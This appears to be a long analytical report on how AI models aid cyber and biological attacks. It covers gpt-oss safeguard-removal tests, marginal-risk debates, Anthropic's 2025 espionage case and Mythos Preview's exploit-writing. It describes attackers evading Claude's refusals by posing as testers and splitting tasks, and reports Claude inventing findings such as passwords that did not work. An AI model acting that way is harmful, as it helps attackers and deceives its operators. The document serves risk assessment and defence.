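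The cybersecurity results were much weaker. Tuning slightly improved the model's score on professional-level hacking puzzles, but the change was within the margin of error, and every version scored below o3. In five simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing its refusals did not help. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management or abandoning promising approaches too early.

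Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts may be feasible for someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker who has to stay unnoticed on a live system.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High capability in biology or cybersecurity, and the company released it. The conclusion is well supported for cybersecurity. In biology the margin was thin, and Wallace and colleagues concede that larger training sets or better tools might have drawn out more ability. OpenAI had just treated ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. The same precaution is arguably more justified for gpt-oss, because OpenAI cannot recall the model once it has released the weights.

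The study also tested changes to the training data, a protection that might survive release. OpenAI had removed hazardous material from the data and roughly halved the share of several biology datasets. If this had worked well, gpt-oss should have been worse at biology than o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction, but the two scored about the same. Tse and colleagues are more hopeful about filtering, citing later studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted tampering far better than models given safeguards after training. They acknowledge that a user can still supply the missing information through documents or a search tool.

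### The marginal-risk argument

OpenAI's second question was about marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines as the added risk of releasing a model openly compared with existing alternatives. One more model adds little risk if an attacker can already download an equally capable one. Google applied the same reasoning to its own releases. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 policy paper from Stanford University, built a framework for judging open releases around marginal risk and found that existing studies of misuse rarely assessed it rigorously.

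Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most biology tests, at least one of these models scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before tuning and without web access. With tuning and web access, gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the four. In SecureBio's tests, it scored about 3 to 5 points above the DeepSeek model, which also had web access.

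OpenAI did not tune the rival models, so this second comparison favours gpt-oss and probably overstates how much capability it added. But on one new test of laboratory troubleshooting, gpt-oss was clearly ahead of its rivals even before tuning. Wallace and colleagues therefore wrote that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers state the increase in absolute terms, because a small percentage increase in a large existing danger can mean a lot of harm. For example, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

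### Many small increases

The main objection is that small increases accumulate. Suppose 100 attackers use unguarded models and 1% of them succeed. Ten developers then release models in turn, each raising the success rate by another 0.2 percentage points. Each release adds only 0.2 expected successful attacks, but together they raise the expected total from 1 to 3. A rule that blocked any release adding more than 0.5 expected successful attacks would allow all ten, but it would block a single release that added 2.

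A forum post, *marginal risk is bs*, adds that developers can always satisfy such a rule by taking smaller steps, and that the total risk rises faster with more developers. In its example, ten companies each raise the risk by 1% a month, or about 10% combined. If that continued for a year, the risk would more than triple.

Wallace and colleagues give the same warning about their own method, and say that developers must also consider absolute risk. One way is to keep the baseline fixed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with a world without modern AI from comparisons with the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. OpenAI used both for gpt-oss. Its High threshold for biology compares a model with the tools of 2021, and it also compared gpt-oss with rival open models. Using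 both gave some protection against accumulation, since a model could reach the High threshold even if existing open models were equally capable.

Another reply, made in the *International AI Safety Report*, is to set a limit on tolerable risk beforehand and compare each increase with it. In principle, this would stop the drift. But the developer whose release happened to cross the limit would have to hold back because of risk that others had added, and its restraint would achieve little if the next developer went ahead. A shared limit therefore needs someone with authority over all the developers. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticizes such decisions for relying on a changing standard and internal rules, without outside oversight. It reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba followed within weeks with similarly capable open models and presented no comparable evaluations.

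Supporters of open release can also answer that defences improve in the meantime. Defenders can run an open model on their own systems and adapt it, without sending sensitive code to another company. Tse and colleagues accordingly treat society's resilience as part of the threshold, so the same model may be acceptable in a well-defended society but not in a poorly defended one. They still advise developers to review periodically whether cumulative trends call for a different threshold. The accumulation objection seems strongest where defences improve slowly, as in biology, and weaker for software flaws that maintainers can fix.

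### When open models catch up with closed ones

The same argument can justify weaker safeguards on closed models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that the safety policies of at least six companies referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's policy allowed the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to confirm this rigorously, announce the change, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

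Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make this judgement reliably. The argument assumes that attackers know about the less protected model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using two models together. An attacker who struggles to run a large open model might do much better with a familiar chatbot whose filters have just been relaxed. Williams and colleagues also compare the companies to the owners of five asbestos mines. A worker falls ill after working at all five, when exposure at any two would have been enough. Each owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet some courts would hold all of them liable.

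Whether the argument applies depends on how far open models trail. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, has been measuring this gap. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026, about eight months behind the leading US models. The model also did worse in CAISI's private tests than DeepSeek's own report had suggested. A competitor that relied on DeepSeek's published scores could have relaxed its safeguards too soon.

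By June the gap between open and closed models had narrowed on some measures. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and its safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. After GLM-5.2's release, a filter on a closed model as capable as Opus 4.6 could do less to keep such help from a determined attacker. For the same reason, the results of another open-weight model, Kimi K2.7, later mattered in the dispute over Claude Fable 5.

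The most advanced closed models were still well ahead. In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target in 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated company network, it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts.

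That one success shows that a model intended for open release could attack a small, weakly defended network by itself once inside. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result is weaker evidence of the risk to well-run companies. The testers had also switched off the US models' outer safeguards, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. An attacker who cannot get past a closed model's filters may find a weaker open model more useful.

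The two institutes published their findings on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. The timing matters because nobody can reverse such a release, and governments have not always been so quick. A former State Department official recalls in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then went unpublished for months.

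Z.ai was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company announced in August that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks. Selected security partners got access first. Tse and colleagues present this as a good example of staged release, though Z.ai co-wrote their framework. The delay gives defenders time to find and fix some flaws, but the eventual release is permanent, so Z.ai must still judge that the capability is acceptable in anyone's hands.

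A developer also learns little afterwards about whether that judgement was right. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that American businesses already widely use Chinese open-weight models, and that much of this use is hard to track.

### Specifying the attacker before the test

OpenAI described the attacker it had in mind for gpt-oss in more detail than most developers do. In a master's project submitted at Tsinghua University in June 2026, Zhang surveyed the safety policies of twelve developers. One, the start-up Magic, specified a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and some described no attacker at all. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had published very little on the subject.

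Zhang proposes that developers choose a level for each of the six attributes before testing. Money, for example, runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months. One sample profile is a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone for several months, with a university laboratory but little money and only basic AI skills. This person already has the relevant knowledge, so Zhang recommends recruiting participants with real expertise and testing whether the model helps them plan. Another profile is a group of five criminals who are good with AI but know little about their target and want a quick profit. For this group, the test should measure, over several sessions, how much the model speeds up research on the target.

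Such profiles would change how a reader interprets the gpt-oss results. The figure of 367 attempts is reassuring if the attacker has a day and must avoid detection, but much less so if the attacker has six months and a private copy of the software. The profiles would also expose a gap in the biology assessment. OpenAI simulated an expert in machine learning with a large budget, but its threshold is about helping novices in biology, and no novices took part.

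A single profile would still miss the case in which experts remove the safeguards and novices use the altered model. An assessment of an open-weight model should probably pair a profile of whoever alters the model with a profile of whoever uses it. Zhang's scheme lets evaluators fill in as many profiles as they like, but it does not require this pairing.

Zhang wants developers to publish the profiles in their safety policies and explain in each model's documentation how the tests matched them. An independent body would check both and keep a public register, with the profiles recorded before the results are known. A developer could then no longer dismiss a worrying result by deciding that the attacker in the test was unrealistic. Zhang deliberately leaves open how much risk is acceptable, so a government could learn from a completed profile whom a model would help, and by how much, but would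 still have to decide whether to allow its release.

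## The 2025 espionage campaign: what recorded misuse adds

Before a test, an evaluator has to guess who might attack and how hard they would try. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an actual campaign, in which a group used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against roughly thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September, linked the group to the Chinese state and confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

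### What Anthropic observed

The human attackers chose the targets. Claude then looked for weaknesses in the targets' networks, wrote and tested exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The attackers got past Claude's refusal training by posing as security testers and dividing the work into tasks that each looked harmless.

Anthropic estimated from the volume, speed and pattern of the requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. In a shorter summary, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per hacking campaign. The summary first gave the peak rate as thousands of requests per second, but Anthropic corrected this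 the next day to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

The 80 to 90% figure leaves out a lot of human labour. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the hardest part was building the software framework around Claude, which people did. He also estimated that the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude.

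Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified the affected organisations and shared information with the authorities. It then improved its cyber classifiers and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

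### The dispute over evidence

Security researchers objected that outsiders could not check this account. Reports of intrusions usually include indicators of compromise, technical traces such as the addresses of the attacker's computers. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that another organisation that finds the same traces in its own systems can infer that the same campaign reached it. Anthropic's report included no such indicators. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report gave defenders nothing to act on, and that the techniques were standard and already detectable with existing tools.

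Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. This largely answers the complaint about defence, at least for those partners, but it does not let anyone else verify the report. Even published indicators would have confirmed mainly that an intrusion took place. To check how much of the work Claude did, outsiders would need its session records. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked for this kind of detail, including prompts, failures and how often people had to step in.

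Other critics questioned the company's motives. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Anthropic's competitor Meta, told a US senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. LeCun was accusing Anthropic of exaggerating the danger to obtain rules that would favour it. But Anthropic also admitted that its safeguards had failed and that the model had made things up, which weighs against the accusation.

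Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group asked in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* why a model would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when other users have more trouble. Tentler partly misread the figure, which measures Claude's share of the work, not the share of requests it accepted.

### What a recorded attack can establish

If Anthropic's account is accurate, people selected real organisations, entered their systems and took their data. That would establish that people intended and attempted misuse, which no laboratory test can do. The case also shows that refusal training failed in use and that monitoring detected the campaign only after some targets had lost data. Anthropic gave the date of detection but not the date the campaign began, so readers cannot tell how long detection took.

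It is much harder to say what the attackers would have achieved without Claude. Anthropic described the group as well-resourced and found that it relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools. If the group could have assigned ten people to the job, it might have broken into the same organisations anyway. In that case, Claude saved labour without adding any intrusions to this campaign, though the people freed up could have attacked someone else. Easterly also objected that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had accelerated and which standard tools could have done.

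Saving that much labour matters most to groups that cannot hire ten specialists. Anthropic warned that less experienced and less well-funded groups could now carry out attacks on this scale. The prediction is reasonable, but a single campaign by a well-funded state group is weak evidence for it.

### New attacks and faster old ones in 2026

Better evidence on smaller groups came the following year. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found that the methods it had seen in the 2025 campaign had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

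Most of the cyber cases were faster or larger versions of familiar attacks. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft and extortion, used Claude to search for exposed passwords and move through victims' systems. In one case, they used a single stolen developer credential to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic notes that criminals did this before AI, but argues that AI has increased the scale and severity. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware and to rewrite the malware until they no longer did. Attackers have long changed their malware to evade detection, but each new detection used to give defenders more time.

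Two other cases involved flaws that nobody had publicly reported. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates ran an automated search for flaws in network and security products. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, and the group confirmed several flaws in a major security product in its own laboratory. A French-speaking activist used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and used it to break into at least four sites. Skilled people have found such flaws for decades without AI, so these cases are new mainly in how few people were involved and how quickly they worked.

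Anthropic concluded that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The activist's campaign supports this better than the undergraduates' campaign, since one of the students had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. Anthropic judges uplift here by speed, scale and depth, but it never saw the same people work without AI, so its claims about uplift are expert judgements rather than measurements.

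The new report is easier to check than the 2025 one. Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several groups, and Microsoft had already described one of the Russian group's methods in July. This corroborates the attacks, but outsiders still have to rely on Anthropic for how much Claude contributed to them.

### The cases nobody counts

Anthropic describes these cases as the most notable and novel it found, and says they are not typical misuse. They are therefore evidence of what some attackers have done, but not of how common such attacks are. A separate Anthropic analysis drew on 832 accounts that the company had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which it found through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The true total would be about 920 if those methods caught 90% of the offending accounts, and over 8,300 if they caught 10%. A larger count the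 next year could likewise mean more misuse or better detection.

Some attackers are especially hard to detect. For a month, the French-speaking activist used only stolen API keys (the codes that give a customer's software access to a model) and mixed the attack traffic with that of the keys' owners. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In such cases, the activity appears in the company's records under an honest customer's account. When an attacker runs a downloaded open-weight model, the developer has no record of the activity.

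The attackers that a company detects may also differ from those it misses. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely watched American service when they had private models available, and suspected they wanted publicity. If that is right, we can learn little from the 2025 campaign about groups that want to stay hidden.

An absence of reports is weak evidence of an absence of misuse unless attacks are likely to be detected and reported. Suppose that 20 attacks take place, each with an independent 5% chance of being detected and reported. The chance that none is reported is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If each attack had a 50% chance of being detected and reported, the chance of no reports would be about one in a million.

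This affects how to read Anthropic's statement that it found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic credits these models' stronger safeguards, and may well be right. But Claude Fable 5 was released in June 2026, less than three months before the period ended, and was offline for part of that time. Attackers who used stolen keys to hide their identity may also have gone undetected.

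Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the 2025 campaign, but no threat report also includes a count of defenders doing similar work. Suppose a new filter would have stopped all 832 banned accounts but wrongly blocked 1% of 500,000 legitimate security users (the 1% and the 500,000 are invented). It would have cut off 5,000 defenders, about six for every attacker. That could still be worthwhile if the attackers were dangerous enough, but the number of attackers alone is not enough to decide.

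The two groups can overlap. One ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted.

### PHP2Shell: a feared wave of attacks

The discovery of two serious flaws in PHP in October 2026 tested the fear that AI would let attackers exploit newly published flaws almost at once. PHP is a programming language behind about 70% of websites, and the flaws became known as PHP2Shell. Whittaker (2026) recounts in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers noticed several worrying bugs in 2024 but left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026, researchers at the security company Calif used AI to help build working exploits. They told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and the biggest web hosts received fixes before the public release on 21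 October.

Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to work out what was wrong. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it and millions by the next day. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts even earlier, to 17 October. Whittaker infers that a few highly skilled people had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

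Successes were much rarer. On 22 October officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan said they had not seen an attack succeed (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). The vice-president of the BSI, Germany's cyber agency, said the agency had expected attackers to move much faster. Experts could write an exploit, since a team at the security start-up Tolmo reported doing so in less than a day. But many specialists thought most attacks would need an exploit tailored to the target.

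The security firm GreyNoise runs deliberately vulnerable servers as decoys, so it could count failures as well as successes. Its *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) lists 209,276 attempts by the evening of 28 October and two confirmed successes, both from the same address. That is about one success per 105,000 attempts. By the next day the firm had seen at least six successes.

A more careful attacker did far better in a campaign described in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026). The security company Dream uncovered the campaign and attributed it to a Chinese group. The group narrowed about 19,000 firewalls to 240 suitable targets and compromised 24 of them (10%), using an exploit written for those firewalls together with a second flaw. Two of the servers appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Dream found that the group had installed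 Claude Code and used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi, but this does not establish how much these tools contributed.

Most of those attacks took place on 23 and 24 October, but Dream's findings became public only around the 29th. For several days, the public record contained almost no successful attacks even though a serious campaign was under way or complete.

Early reports of success can also be wrong. Palo Alto Networks announced that attackers had used PHP2Shell to enter a European government agency, where the pattern of their commands suggested an AI agent. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports that the company later retracted its claim about how the attackers got in. It had seen an intrusion involving a vulnerable PHP application, but could not confirm that the attackers had used the PHP2Shell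 flaws. The case may therefore still be an example of AI-assisted misuse, but it no longer counts towards the PHP2Shell total.

Attackers can move quickly, despite the small number of confirmed successes here. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* reports that attackers were exploiting a different WordPress flaw about 90 minutes after WordPress released an emergency patch for it in July 2026. Searchlight Cyber, which had found that flaw, dates the first reports of mass exploitation to two days after the patch. Attackers could exploit it without a password or any unusual set-up, whereas PHP2Shell was difficult to exploit. That difference probably explains more of the contrast between the two cases than access to AI does, since attackers would have had similar access in July and October.

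In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The alarm helped keep the number of victims down, so that number alone cannot show whether it had. Web hosts had installed fixes in advance, and Japanese banks and airlines took services offline. Whittaker credits the months of secrecy with preventing many break-ins, but also thinks defenders were lucky that the flaws were so hard to exploit. Many servers were still unpatched at the end of October, and on 23 November Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* another flaw that reopened the same route of attack.

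## Claude Mythos Preview: holding back a model because of what it demonstrated

On 7 April 2026, six months before PHP2Shell, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but limited access to selected defenders, to give them a head start on serious software flaws. The programme, called Project Glasswing, gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

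Anthropic's argument was mainly about timing. It expected models like Mythos Preview to favour defenders eventually, because developers would catch flaws before shipping their code, but it thought attackers might gain more in the short term. It also expected other companies to build equally capable models soon, so a restricted release could delay the danger but not prevent it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction.

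Project Glasswing limits who can use the model much more than what they can ask it. Classifiers monitor three kinds of use: those that are almost always harmful, such as writing computer worms; high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits; and everyday dual uses, such as looking for vulnerabilities. They do not block anything, because the partners need the model for this work. For a general release, Anthropic planned to block the almost always harmful uses and, in many or most cases, the high-risk dual uses.

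According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's testers were most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine those into complete attacks. Much of the later dispute was about finding flaws, which concerned them less.

### What the model did

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic's own security researchers, is the fullest account. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program and tested its guesses. Many copies worked in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the files that Claude had ranked as most likely to contain flaws. A final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real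 and important.

The researchers concentrated on zero-days, which are previously unknown flaws that a model cannot have memorised. Most of those the model found were memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write memory that it should not touch. Software tools can confirm these almost perfectly. The model also found logic flaws, such as a login page that lets people in without a password, and weaknesses in widely used cryptography libraries. It found flaws in closed-source products too, after reconstructing plausible source code from the finished program.

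| Target | What the model found | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for security | A 27-year-old flaw in its network code | An attacker could crash machines remotely |
| FFmpeg, a video library | A 16-year-old flaw | A crash that would be hard to turn into an attack |
| FreeBSD, another operating system | A 17-year-old flaw in a file-sharing service | Complete control of a server over the internet |
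| Linux kernel | Several flaws, used in combination | Complete control for someone who already had an ordinary account |
| Major web browsers | Several flaws, used in combination | Working exploits, some of which staff helped to extend |
| Software that isolates virtual machines | A memory flaw | No working exploit |

The amount of human help varied. In the FreeBSD case, nobody intervened between the first request and the finished exploit. An outside company had shown that Claude Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance. For some of the browser attacks, the model found and combined the flaws alone, and the researchers then worked with it to make the result more severe. Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked the model for a remote exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. That anecdote suggests that non-experts could benefit, but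 Carlini and colleagues do not say how many such overnight attempts failed, and the engineers worked for the company that built the model.

Mythos Preview differs most clearly from earlier models in its ability to write exploits. Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more attempts. However, Anthropic found that almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws. With those removed, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models, and across both versions of the test it exploited four distinct flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, which confines malicious code, so these exploits would not have been enough to take over a real user's computer.

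Another test used about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash the model could cause on a scale of 1 to 5. Opus 4.6's highest result was a single level 3 crash. Mythos Preview reached level 5, full control of the program's behaviour, on ten fully patched targets. That is about one entry point in 700, which would be a good rate for an attacker who will accept any target, though a poor one for an attacker who needs to break into a particular program.

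Cost matters for the same reason. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The whole search took about a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000, and also produced several dozen other findings.

Anthropic did not train the model specifically for any of this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, and add that the same improvements made the model better at fixing flaws. If they are right, a developer could not easily remove the dangerous skill without losing the useful one, which leaves access limits and filters as the main options.

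### How many finds were real

In April Anthropic claimed to have found thousands of serious vulnerabilities but could describe very few, because maintainers had fully patched under 1% of them. For some of the others it published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a document that reveal nothing about its contents. When Anthropic later releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed, so publishing the hash commits the company to a claim that outsiders can eventually check. Carlini and colleagues concede that a hash is no evidence of what the document contains, which could be an empty page.

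The first evidence of the model's accuracy came from 198 reports that hired experts had reviewed by hand. The experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (22 May 2026) gives weaker results from a larger sample. In a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, the model reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) deserved the high or critical rating.

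Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 reports and projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The projection assumes that the unreviewed reports resemble the reviewed ones, which may not be true if reviewers started with the most promising ones. The 1,094 confirmed cases alone are a large number for a few months' work. The partners' total of more than 10,000 serious flaws is harder to assess because Anthropic gave no similar breakdown.

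Fixing the flaws took much longer than finding them. By the same date Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%. Many were still within the usual 90-day period, and Anthropic thought its count missed some patches. But several maintainers had asked it to slow down because they could not keep up. A head start helps defenders only to the extent that they can fix flaws while it lasts. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company extended access to about 150 more organisations in June. This put more people to work on repairs but also created more places from which access could leak.

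Software makers have reported mixed results. Mozilla fixed 22 security flaws in Firefox after a scan with Opus 4.6. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws* reports that Mythos Preview then found 271 in a later version. The comparison was not controlled, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but a tenfold difference is hard to explain by effort alone. A Mythos Preview scan of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, found only one vulnerability, of low severity. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, called the model "an amazingly successful marketing stunt".

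The forum essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* replies that people and other AI tools had already examined curl unusually thoroughly, and that curl offers attackers fewer openings than a browser does. This is probably part of the explanation. In autumn 2026, however, an Anthropic service called OSS Scanner found a high-severity flaw in curl, which Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, ranks among the worst in a long time. Unless that flaw was new, the earlier scan had missed something important. The service also reported 45 lesser vulnerabilities. Curl's maintainers accepted five of these and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs, and only one report was completely wrong. Anthropic does not appear to have said which model the service uses, so these results are better evidence about the service's methods than about Mythos Preview.

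### Independent tests and defended systems

The British institute UK AISI, which had no product to sell, tested the model on its own exercises. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. Each puzzle tests only one skill, so the institute also tested the model on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from first exploration to complete takeover. It estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

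UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, the first time any model had done so. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, assuming the attempts were independent. The model failed a second simulation, built around industrial control equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the result showed little about its skill with industrial machinery.

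In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes results of six successes in ten attempts on the company network and three in ten on the industrial one. An earlier failed test had therefore remained informative for only about a month.

These simulations were easier than real attacks. They had no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for triggering an alarm. The institute also gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once inside, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

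Anthropic's demonstrations fill part of this gap. Carlini and colleagues say that, except in the Firefox test, they ran their exploits against software with all its protections switched on, so the demonstrations show that the model could defeat some of the technical barriers built into up-to-date programs. However, in several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the model found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely but was unable to exploit any of them. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layered protections.

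Even if an attacker has an exploit for a flaw that nobody else knows about, staff at a well-run organisation may notice unusual traffic, cut off the infected machine or limit what it can reach. None of the demonstrations measured how often such defences would stop the model. Researchers who can choose among a thousand projects will also show the ones where the model succeeded, which establishes that success is possible but not how likely it is on a target that someone else picks. A bank's security team can reasonably conclude from this evidence that it should patch faster, but it cannot work out its chance of being hacked.

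UK AISI said it planned to build simulations with active defenders and a penalty for being noticed, which would provide better evidence. Until then, the demonstrations are strong evidence that the model reduces the work needed to produce an exploit, but weak evidence about whether it can carry out a complete attack on a defended organisation.

### Whether smaller models could do the same

Withholding Mythos Preview would have protected very little if cheap public models could already do what it did. AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding flaws, argued that much of the skill was already widely available. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's founder, Fort, describes how the company gave small models the code containing the showcased FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws.

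All eight models tested found the FreeBSD flaw, including the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. But the models had received only the faulty function and an explanation of where its data came from. For the subtler OpenBSD flaw, the request also included a hint to consider the kind of arithmetic error involved. Even so, only the larger gpt-oss model identified the whole problem, and Kimi K2 identified part of it.

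A reader then pointed out that the smaller gpt-oss model still reported a vulnerability after the FreeBSD code had been fixed. Fort repeated the test three times per model and published the results. Every model found the flaw in the old code every time, but the smaller gpt-oss model, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 also reported a vulnerability in the repaired code every time. Only the larger gpt-oss model judged both versions correctly in every run. A model that calls all code vulnerable will detect every flaw, but its reports will be useless. The FreeBSD kernel has about 35,000 source files, so a scanner that raised one false alarm in 1% of them (a hypothetical rate) would produce 350 false alarms.

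Semgrep, a security company that sells code-scanning tools, tested five models without the hints, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. It gave them the entire file containing each flaw and ran each model eight times. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports that none gave a fully correct answer for either flaw. GPT-5.4 came closest, naming the right FreeBSD function as its main finding in two of eight runs. When Semgrep supplied only the faulty function, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the nature of the FreeBSD flaw every time. The OpenBSD flaw remained difficult. Opus 4.6 identified all three of its parts only once, and Gemini missed it in all eight runs.

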